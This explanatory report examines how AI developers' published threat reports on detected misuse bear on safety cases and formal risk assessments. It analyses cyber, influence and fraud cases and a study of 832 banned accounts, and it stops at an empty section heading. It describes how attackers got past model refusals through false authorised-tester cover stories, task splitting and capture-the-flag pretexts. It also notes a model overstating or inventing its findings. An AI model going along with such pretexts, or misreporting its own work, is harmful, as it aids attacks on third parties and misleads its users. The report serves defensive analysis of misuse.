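# AI developers' threat reports on observed misuse as evidence in safety cases

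## Threat reports, safety cases and the question that connects them

Companies that develop large AI models publish two kinds of document about the harm those models can do. A threat report describes malicious use that the developer detected and disrupted, usually as a series of case studies. A formal risk assessment rates a model's risks under the developer's own safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what protections each level requires. It is unclear how much the misuse that developers catch has changed their formal risk assessments.

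Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published one of each within four weeks in 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers catastrophic risks in 186 pages. The report uses three threat models, which are descriptions of who or what might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions), the automation of research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rates the risks in words, and its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

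On 10 September Anthropic followed with a threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It sorts its cases into seven harm areas: hacking, fraud, surveillance, covert influence campaigns, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (the unauthorised use of one model's output to train another). The threat actors (the people or groups behind the malicious activity) range from suspected state espionage services to operators of fake dating apps. ABC News, in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), highlighted the cyberattacks, the surveillance and the research that could have led to biological weapons.

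The risk report covers developments up to 15 July, and the threat report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the company could have held a good part of the misuse evidence while it was still assessing risk. The reports overlap much less in subject than in time, because only one of the seven harm areas, biological misuse, has an obvious counterpart among the three threat models.

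### What a safety case is

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for the most capable AI systems. It argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do so.

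A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot that knows a good deal of chemistry. It claims that the release will not appreciably raise the chance of an amateur making a poison gas. It argues first that an amateur would need dozens of detailed answers, and that a classifier (a separate model that screens requests and answers) blocks nearly all of them. Second, it argues that anyone who keeps trying loses the account within a day. The evidence for the first step is the results of hired testers who spent weeks trying to get past the classifier, and the evidence for the second is the developer's own log of bans.

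Then an investigator at the company finds a user who split the questions into harmless-looking pieces and carried on for three weeks. This contradicts "within a day" and weakens the step about the classifier. It is harder to tell whether the release was unsafe, because the chatbot's answers may have been wrong, or the same information may have been available in a library. The developer has to check how much of the argument rested on the broken step, which it can do only if somebody wrote the argument down.

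Most of what developers publish is looser than this. They issue system cards, which accompany a new model and report its test results and safeguards (measures that prevent, detect or limit misuse). Some also issue periodic risk reports. Either kind of document can give a rating and many test results without stating every step that leads from the results to the rating. Anthropic introduced its risk reports with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the first report, Anthropic set out to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and the measures in place against misuse and accidents.

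The misalignment section of the August report comes closest to being a safety case. Anthropic builds it from eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that its own threat modelling is sufficient, and adds a list of limitations. The LessWrong post describes the other two threat models as less formalised. Evidence about malicious users would bear most directly on one of these, the threat model for chemical and biological weapons.

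Explicitness matters because it lets outsiders check the argument. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined one section of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on the published text and non-public material from Anthropic. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be right.

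On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The guidelines cover training runs, and the incidents they would have staff investigate involve misalignment rather than misuse by customers. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and from there to release. That document covers misuse as part of protecting models already on the market.

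OpenAI's formal ratings come from an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

### Uplift, and compared with what

Much of the argument about misuse concerns uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with a model than with the other means they have. A thief gains little by asking a chatbot for something printed in every locksmith's manual, but may gain a lot by getting a working plan for a particular vault.

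Developers do not always measure uplift against the same baseline. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm was caused "with AI versus without AI", and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A safety case about one model needs a stricter baseline, because the other means available in 2026 include other companies' models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI noted that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work, and gave a Chinese influence operator as an example. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that a Russian state group used against Ukraine, which drew its commands from an openly available Chinese model. An operation can therefore depend heavily on AI without depending much on any one developer's product. Banning the account involved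 is still useful, but it does not show the developer how much danger its own model added.

### Four kinds of claim

A misuse case can bear on four kinds of claim in a safety case, and they call for different evidence.

Some claims are about what the model can do. In one of the September cases, hackers whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage had AI agents rebuild their malware until security products stopped flagging it. The malware was tested against real defences, which a laboratory test can only imitate. A success like this sets a minimum for the model's ability, but a failure is much less informative because the operator may have been clumsy. The minimum is also specific to the model used. Apart from one distillation case, the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, while the misalignment argument in the August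 risk report is mainly about two more capable models, Mythos 5 and its unreleased successor, Model 2.

Other claims are about whether the safeguards work. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an actor with links to China who asked Gemini, Google's model, to find weaknesses in a system the actor had already broken into. Gemini declined. The actor then posed as a contestant in a capture-the-flag competition, a game in which security specialists practise hacking, and got useful help. Google points out that the same questions would be benign if a real contestant asked them. One such case is enough to refute the claim that a safeguard always works. A careful developer would instead claim that the safeguard nearly always works, or that getting round it takes more effort than most attackers will make, and one case does not refute either claim.

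A third group concerns who the threat actors are, what they want, and how they work. A case study can correct a threat model that includes the wrong people or the wrong steps. Anthropic's investigators write that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, since lone individuals now run campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. If that is right, any argument that assumes amateurs cannot organise a complex attack needs re-examining. A case study can also show that a threat model overstates how much AI has changed. OpenAI said that two influence operations it exposed in October 2026 closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

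The last kind of claim is about how much risk remains with safeguards in place. To support it, a developer needs to know how often people attempt a given misuse, how often they succeed, how bad the results are, and how much goes undetected. Published cases provide very little of this information. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That selection makes sense for warning other defenders, but it means the number of cases can't be used to estimate how often misuse occurs.

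Claims about remaining risk depend on the other three, though not always in an obvious way. A reported case of misuse can disprove a claim about a safeguard without changing the overall risk rating, if the developer never relied much on that safeguard or believes the model is too weak in the relevant field to matter. A case can also raise the estimate of risk even if no safeguard failed, by revealing a group of attackers that nobody had considered.

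### The reports since 2024

AI developers have been publishing threat reports for less than three years. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft jointly disclosed that state-affiliated threat actors had been using OpenAI's models. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish reports of this kind. OpenAI had published a report on covert influence operations in May 2024, and it published collections of cases in February, June and October 2025 and on 25 February 2026.

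After that OpenAI's reports became narrower and more frequent:

- On 10 June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* dealt with two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, that posted about data centres and American technology policy.
- On 25 August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerned a single operation built around a sham think tank.
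- On 30 September, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.
- On 8 October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered the Russian and Iranian operations that Antoniuk wrote about.

Google published its first such analysis, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, in January 2025 and updated it on 5 November that year. Its threat analysts also study malware and criminal forums in general, so they report on the abuse of other companies' models as well as Gemini. Microsoft has a similarly wide view. In July 2026 its threat intelligence team described a method of stealing data and delivering malware that it called CaptiveCrunch. Two months later Anthropic found that an actor it had banned had used the same method against hotel guests through the hotels' wireless networks. Such corroboration from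 a company that can see the victims' side is valuable because readers usually have only the developer's word for what happened on its platform.

Anthropic's series began in March 2025 and continued in August and November. The November report was about a suspected state-sponsored campaign of largely autonomous attacks. In the next report, published in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the same way of operating had since spread to every class of actor it investigated.

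### Three possible answers

This evidence may relate to the formal assessments in three ways. It may have changed developers' conclusions about risk, in which case one would expect to find an assessment where the company gives observed misuse as a reason for a rating, a threshold or a release decision. It may have changed only the safeguards, so that the company retrains a classifier, closes accounts or adds an identity check without changing its stated view of the danger. Or the two kinds of work may have stayed separate, with investigators and risk assessors each publishing their own documents.

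Anthropic says it used what it learned from each of its September cases to strengthen its safeguards, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used the findings to improve both its classifiers and Gemini itself. The companies are describing their own conduct, but their accounts are specific enough to take as a starting point. Showing that threat reports also changed risk conclusions requires more evidence, because a rating can change for many reasons and a threat report published around the same time may have had nothing to do with it.

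Separation is the hardest of the three to establish, because if a public assessment contains no misuse cases, the assessors may have ignored them or weighed them in a part that outsiders cannot read. Anthropic redacted at least one appendix of its February risk report, and its August report has a passage on the scope of redactions. The answer could also differ by field. The August report has a threat model for biological weapons but none for fraud or influence operations, so it has no separate rating for either that even an alarming case could change.

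## How developers detect, select and publish misuse cases

A misuse case goes through several stages before anyone can cite it in a risk assessment. Software or an outsider flags an account, and an investigator reviews what the user did. The company then decides who is probably behind the account, whether to ban them, whom to warn, and whether to tell the public. Evidence is lost during this process, and some of what remains is distorted.

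### From the first alert to the ban

Anthropic gets its first alerts from detection systems and user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Developers also use what they know about existing groups to guide their searches. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint findings concentrated on threat actors that analysts already knew, according to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). Investigators who search that way will find familiar groups more easily than new ones.

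Automated alerts depend on requests looking suspicious, but many criminal requests look ordinary. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes a North Korean group, Jasper Sleet, whose members take remote technology jobs under false identities. They have asked chatbots for lists of plausible names, summaries of the skills in job advertisements, and help answering colleagues' messages. An honest office worker might ask for any of these. Developers are therefore more likely to catch people who ask for malware than people who ask for a polite e-mail for a dishonest purpose.

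Once an account is under suspicion, investigators can often read the user's plans in the user's own words. OpenAI found that a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement had been asking ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics of the government. Few outsiders see such material, but users may exaggerate or lie in it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam run from Cambodia against Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI warned that these messages were its main evidence and that it could not verify the sums.

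Influence operations are easier to check because they leave public traces. In June 2025 Nimmo and colleagues described accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their propaganda work. The steps in the review closely matched what the investigators saw on social media. The same network had generated 220 comments about a video attacking a Pakistani activist, and TikTok showed 199 comments under the video, so most of the apparent reaction was probably fake. To check a fraud in a comparable way, investigators would need the victims' bank records.

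Next, the investigator has to work out which accounts are controlled by the same person or group. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who register accounts automatically, reach models through intermediary services and keep switching accounts. Other attackers use a real customer's access. Anthropic found that an extortion group had stolen an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software to the model, and had used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Mistakes in linking accounts can make one group look like several minor offenders, or several unrelated users look like one major operation.

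Attribution, or judging who is responsible, usually relies on indirect signs. OpenAI's investigators placed one group in mainland China because its members wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, worked mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The group claimed to represent a consultancy in Hong Kong, where people normally write Traditional characters. Nimmo and colleagues could not determine where a set of fraudulent job applicants were, and reported only that they behaved like workers whom others had publicly tied to North Korea. Anthropic used similar wording in September 2026 when it linked a hacking group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state group.

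Two companies that attribute misuse by its resemblance to previously reported actors may name the same culprit because both relied on the same earlier report. Their agreement would then add little to a safety case. Developers may also mislabel a new kind of actor, or leave it unlabelled, because it resembles none in the literature.

Banning an account protects potential victims, but it also stops the developer from observing the operation. In the Chinese case, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the police had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. If OpenAI had closed the account after the refusal, its investigators would have recorded a successful safeguard and seen no sign that the campaign took place.

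Early bans also make it hard to know how much harm they prevented. Nimmo and colleagues judged that the Chinese propaganda network was in its infancy when OpenAI cut it off, so its small audience is weak evidence of how many people it might have reached later. Some actors try to come back after a ban. OpenAI banned accounts connected to a marketing company in the Philippines that was flooding social media with political comments, and the investigators believed that the company then tried to return several times.

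Developers then share their findings with others. Anthropic gives partners in government and industry technical indicators and descriptions of attackers' methods, and OpenAI has similar arrangements. Sharing can bring out information that the developer lacks. OpenAI found a group of scammers posing as law firms that recover lost money, and the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings about the same scheme. More often, the public never learns what the recipients found. Nimmo and colleagues wrote that judging the success of the fraudulent job applicants' scheme would take information from several parties, and that OpenAI did not have it.

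### What each company can see

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly see what happens on their own platforms, such as what users ask and how the models answer. They supplement this with public posts, websites and other companies' reports. They see less when a user switches to other tools. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues described a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. Work done by people is even harder for the developers to see. OpenAI exposed a Russian front organisation in October 2026, and Antoniuk reported that much of the organisation's published material appeared to be original research by local staff, who did not know whom they were working for.

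Google has the same kind of view of Gemini, and it also gets evidence from victims through Mandiant, its security consultancy, which investigates break-ins at other organisations. In the May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who were planning mass attacks with a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The flaw let an attacker who already had a password skip the second login step. Google's analysts did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, but had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and build the attack. They pointed to the program's textbook style, its many explanatory comments, and a severity rating that the model had apparently invented.

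Microsoft similarly inferred AI assistance from green tick and red cross emojis in a North Korean group's malware, along with chatty comments about what the program was doing. Such clues can show that AI was probably used, but they seldom identify the model or reveal what the attacker asked it. Attackers can also remove them by tidying the code before using it. An attack known only from its code is therefore weak evidence in a safety case about a particular model, although it may be quite informative about attackers in general.

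Microsoft has the broadest view of the four because so many organisations run its software. In October 2025, its *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (Microsoft, 2025) put the company's intake at more than 100 trillion security signals a day, and also drew on incidents that its security teams had investigated. A year later, its annual *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, raised the figure to more than 165 trillion. The report also listed 5.2 billion e-mails screened and 31 million identity risk detections analysed on an average day, and more than 15,000 partners. A signal can be very small, so these totals reflect the reach of Microsoft's products and do not measure how many attacks involved AI.

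Microsoft's reach sometimes allows it to report proportions, which AI developers can rarely do. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes Tycoon2FA, a subscription service for criminals that sent tens of millions of phishing e-mails a month. At its peak, the service accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft was blocking. Microsoft could calculate this share because it counts blocked e-mails whether or not anyone later investigates them.

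Microsoft and Anthropic observe misuse from different positions, which may help explain why they describe AI agents differently. In March 2026 Microsoft had seen attackers experiment with agents but not use them at scale, and it attributed this mainly to poor reliability and operational risk. Six months later Anthropic wrote that AI had directly executed or coordinated most of the operations in its threat report. Practice may well have changed in those months. But Anthropic was also describing a handful of striking cases among users of its own model, while Microsoft was describing attackers at large, including the many who use AI only for small tasks such as editing an e-mail. Both descriptions can be accurate, but it would be unsafe to substitute one for the other in a threat model.

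### Published cases and missing totals

The companies publish a small selection of the misuse they detect. Anthropic picks the unusual cases, and Microsoft cautions that its examples do not cover every technique or actor it has observed. Investigators have good reasons to write up a new method rather than another copy of an old one. The companies probably also hold back some cases to protect a victim or an open investigation. A risk assessor who treated the published cases as a representative sample would overestimate the skill of the average misuser.

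The available totals count banned accounts, so they do not show how common misuse is. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. The count includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country, and Anthropic does not list them separately, so the increase does not show that malicious use grew eightfold. Some bans were also mistakes. Anthropic upheld 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or more than one in ten.

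Child safety is an exception. For the same six months, Anthropic reports 15,079 referrals to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, and shows how it detected most of them. Matching against known images produced 12,614, and a classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018. A comparable table for hacking or fraud would let readers see whether a rise in reported cases came from more misuse or from a new detector. It would be harder to compile because investigators can disagree about whether a user is a criminal or a security researcher, while matching an image to a known file requires no such judgment.

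### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has come closest to producing statistics on malicious use in a study of hacking, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The study covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and the threat intelligence team had found the accounts. Anthropic summarised what each user had done and identified the attack methods from that summary.

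Guru and colleagues then matched the methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security analysts use to describe attacks in common terms. A tactic in the catalogue is an attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as phishing to get into a network. The researchers observed 13,873 actions across the 832 accounts, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques (including the catalogue's finer subdivisions).

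Most of the users wanted help with preparation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the 832 used the model to write malware, while 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. About 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The median account used the model for 16 techniques, but the number of techniques did little to distinguish the dangerous users from the rest. The actor behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in an account that outside experts have disputed, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues say that actor was dangerous because of how it had AI link the steps of an attack together, which has no entry in ATT&CK.

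Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas for security risk multiply their components, so a zero in any component makes the whole score zero. They chose addition so that a user who builds working malware still gets a substantial score even if nobody has found a victim. This suits a team deciding which accounts deserve attention, but it also means, as the researchers acknowledge, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

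The scores fall into four tiers: low, medium, high and critical. The share of accounts rated medium or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as evidence that attackers are using AI for riskier work, though they say better detection may have contributed.

The way the accounts were chosen makes that second explanation hard to dismiss. Anthropic selected the 832 from the accounts it had investigated and banned for such activity because it had enough detail to map them. A user who loses the account after two crude questions leaves much less to map than one who spends weeks inside a victim's network. If Anthropic became better at spotting or documenting the second kind of user, the share of higher-risk accounts would rise even if the population of attackers stayed the same.

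As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 accounts misuse a model for hacking in each half of the year, including 330 higher-risk accounts each time. In the first half, the developer catches and documents 10% of both the higher-risk and the lower-risk accounts. In the second half, it still documents 10% of the lower-risk accounts but 26% of the higher-risk ones.

| | Higher-risk accounts | Lower-risk accounts | Higher-risk share |
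|---|---|---|---|
| All misusing accounts, either half | 330 | 670 | 33% |
| Documented in the first half | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| Documented in the second half | 86 | 67 | 56% |

The share of higher-risk accounts goes from 33% to 56% although the attackers have not changed. The ratio of higher-risk to lower-risk accounts in the sample equals the ratio in the population multiplied by the relative chance of being documented. Going from 33:67 to 56:44 takes a factor of about 2.6, which is large but could build up in stages. If higher-risk accounts became 1.6 times as likely as others to be caught, and 1.6 times as likely, once caught, to leave a detailed record, the combined factor would be almost 2.6.

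Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether detection shifted that far. It could also have shifted the other way. If investigators caught more low-level misuse in the second half, the true rise would be larger than the published one. The scoring also draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change to a classifier could affect both which accounts get caught and how high they score.

Guru and colleagues also point to changes in technique. Between the two halves, use of the model to discover accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while developing attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This pattern fits both their reading and a detector that had become better at finding live intrusions, so it does not help to choose between the explanations. The changes are also modest compared with the jump in risk tiers, and the median number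 of techniques stayed at 16. The jump may have been larger because many accounts were close to the boundary between low and medium, where a small increase in score moves an account up a tier.

The study's strongest evidence concerns what has happened at least once. Dozens of people tried to use Claude to move through networks they had broken into, so a threat model that limited AI's role to writing phishing e-mails would be wrong. The comparisons between accounts are somewhat less secure. Users who attempted lateral movement scored about ten points higher than the rest, but part of that gap may come from the scoring itself, since an intrusion in progress rates higher for impact. The trend is the weakest finding. The study supports the claim that a growing share of the accounts Anthropic documented were higher-risk, but it doesn't establish how much of the increase took place among attackers.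 Guru and colleagues also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, which may be true but can't be established from a set of accounts chosen for the detail available on them.

Anthropic could test the trend without identifying anyone. It could draw a random sample of the accounts it banned for hacking in each period, score both samples with the same version of its classifiers, and report how many accounts had too little detail to score. This would largely remove the effect of choosing well-documented cases, though some bias would remain because the samples would still omit accounts that nobody caught.

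### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

All four companies gain from publishing. Much of Microsoft's article on attackers' use of AI is about the Microsoft products that defend against these attackers, and Google invites readers of its page to request a demonstration of its threat intelligence service. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models under discussion, so a report of a disrupted attack advertises both the model's power and the company's vigilance. Anthropic's list of harms includes distillation, which threatens the company's revenue as well as public safety.

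Policy interests also play a part in which cases developers report. Nimmo and colleagues opened their June 2025 report by citing OpenAI's proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan, and presented the work as part of building "democratic AI" and preventing authoritarian regimes from abusing the technology. Four of the report's ten cases probably came from China. That proportion may fairly reflect what OpenAI found, but it may also partly reflect where the investigators looked. Readers can't check this because they have no list of unpublished cases.

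Disclosure also has drawbacks. Anthropic had to tell its customers that people used Claude to steal hundreds of gigabytes of data for what appears to be Russian espionage, and that a thief ran attacks with a stolen key for weeks. A detailed report can also show attackers how they were caught, or embarrass a victim. A company that cared only about its image could publish much less than these four do, and few outsiders would know what was missing.

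It makes sense to weigh each statement in a threat report separately, because an admission that hurts the company deserves more trust than a reassurance. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that an Android spying program called PROMPTSPY sends the contents of the victim's screen to Gemini and follows the instructions it gets back. This is an admission that Google's own product was misused, and an outside security company, ESET, had already described the program. The statement that Gemini was probably not involved in the attack on the login step may be just as true, but it favours Google, and only Google can read the records that contain the evidence for it.

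## Extortion and espionage: what the cyber cases show

The hacking cases are detailed enough to separate the steps a model carried out from those people did themselves. In the first half of 2025 the model was usually a programming assistant. Nimmo and colleagues described a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to write and repair Windows malware, then hid it in a fake copy of a tool for video gamers. The developer signed up with temporary e-mail addresses and abandoned each account after using it for one improvement. OpenAI found no sign that the malware spread widely. In October 2025 the company reported on Russian-speaking criminals who, when ChatGPT refused to write malware, asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead. In both cases people planned the attack and put the program together.

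### The extortion of 17 organisations

By August 2025, one criminal had handed much more of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how this person, labelled GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

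The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with a cover story (that the user was an authorised security tester), a list of preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems and identified vulnerable ones. During the break-ins, it helped gather passwords and move deeper into the networks, and when security software detected its programs, it disguised them in new ways. It then extracted and sorted the stolen files, used the victims' finances to estimate how much they might pay, and wrote the ransom notes.

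Anthropic says that Claude Code made some of the strategic choices, such as which data to take. But the criminal chose the crime, wrote the instructions, and would have had to collect any payment. The stolen material included patient records, bank details and export-controlled defence documents. Anthropic gives the range of demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage, but writes in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It does not report whether anyone paid.

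Anthropic also doesn't explain how it discovered the campaign. It began building a classifier for this kind of activity after banning the accounts, which suggests it had no such classifier before. The ransom notes and working files it published are simulations, so readers can see roughly what the originals looked like but can't examine them.

### Malware that consults a model

In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers whose malware sends a request to a model after reaching a victim's machine and uses the response, whereas ordinary malware carries its commands with it.

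| Program | What the model does while the program runs | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the program's code to avoid antivirus software | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | Used in real operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the machine for more passwords and keys, using AI tools already installed there | Used in real operations |

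The PROMPTFLUX malware relied on Gemini, but its author had disabled the self-rewriting function in the samples Google examined, and it could not yet break into anything. A Russian state group used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine with a Chinese model. Google considered it the first malware it had seen use a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator. While the victim typed in descriptions of pictures, it obtained commands from the model, ran them, and sent the results to the attackers. The commands were short, and a competent programmer could have written them in advance. The case shows that the method works in the field, but it is little evidence that the model gave the attackers an ability they lacked.

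These cases are easier to check than the extortion case. Ukraine's computer emergency team also reported PROMPTSTEAL, under another name, and anyone with a sample of the program can read its requests to the model in the code. An Iranian state group mistakenly revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key to Google by asking Gemini for help with a script that contained them. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

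Microsoft published a case that month that looks similar on the surface. While investigating a long-running break-in, its incident responders found a backdoor, which they named SesameOp. The attackers hid commands in OpenAI's developer service for the backdoor to collect. They did not use a model's reasoning, so the case shows that an attack can pass through an AI company's systems without providing evidence of what its models can do.

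### The disputed campaign of November 2025

Also in November 2025, Anthropic reported what it considered the first large espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI, and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. MSSP Alert summarised the main figures in *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded at a few. AI agents performed 80% to 90% of the campaign, and people intervened at four to six critical decision points in each attempt.

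The operators had told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests and divided the attack into tasks that looked routine. Claude examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from examining a system to attacking it. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

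The estimate of 80% to 90% refers to labour, which is hard to count. If a model takes a thousand actions while a person makes six decisions, the model has performed more than 99% of the steps, but it does not attack anyone until the person picks a target. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown that would let readers reproduce its figure.

Several security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as domains or network addresses, that let others recognise an attack. He also pointed out that the attackers used off-the-shelf methods that existing security products could detect. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could have got such reliable results from a model that other users find frustrating.

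Anthropic had already conceded part of Tentler's point by stating that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

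The concession is credible because it makes the campaign, and the model, look less impressive. It also allows both sides to be partly right, since a model can perform most of the steps in an attack and still make errors that people have to handle. Beaumont is right that the methods were off-the-shelf, but that doesn't settle much, because familiar methods can do more harm when a small team can apply them to 30 targets at once. The missing indicators are a more serious weakness. Without them, a company that suspected it was a victim had nothing to search for, and no outsider could confirm that the intrusions had happened.

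### Google's findings from February to May 2026

As of February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state-backed attackers gain breakthrough capabilities from AI, but it had become better at connecting what people asked Gemini with what they did afterwards. One unidentified actor used Gemini to look for e-mail addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign against Ukraine and the defence sector. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that the target would be likely to answer.

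A Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for its intrusions. Google reports that Gemini refused the requests that broke its rules, but the group's steady use suggests that it still found the other answers useful. If so, refusals of individual requests are weak evidence of how much help a persistent user got overall.

The February findings also included HONESTCUE, a malicious program that gets the code for its second stage from Gemini. That second stage downloads and launches further malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the request to Gemini would probably look innocent to anyone who did not know its source. Google suspects that a single developer or a small group with modest skills was still testing HONESTCUE, and did not link the program to any known attacker.

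In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. This was the exploit against the second login step of an administration tool, which Google attributed to AI from the style of the code. Well-known criminal groups were working together to use it on a large scale. Google alerted the software's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

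According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the flaw arose because the tool's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the login rule. Conventional scanners look for crashes and mishandled input, and would tend to miss such an error because the code works as written. A language model can compare what the developer seems to have intended with what the code allows. If Google is right about the model's role, the criminals got help with a task that older tools do badly, which makes this stronger evidence about capability than the short commands in PROMPTSTEAL. People still had to plan the operation and obtain valid passwords.

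Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them. A suspected Chinese actor used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. One of its tools kept a record of the target's systems so that the agent could decide on its own which program to run next. Google does not report whether either target was breached.

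### Espionage and extortion in the September 2026 cases

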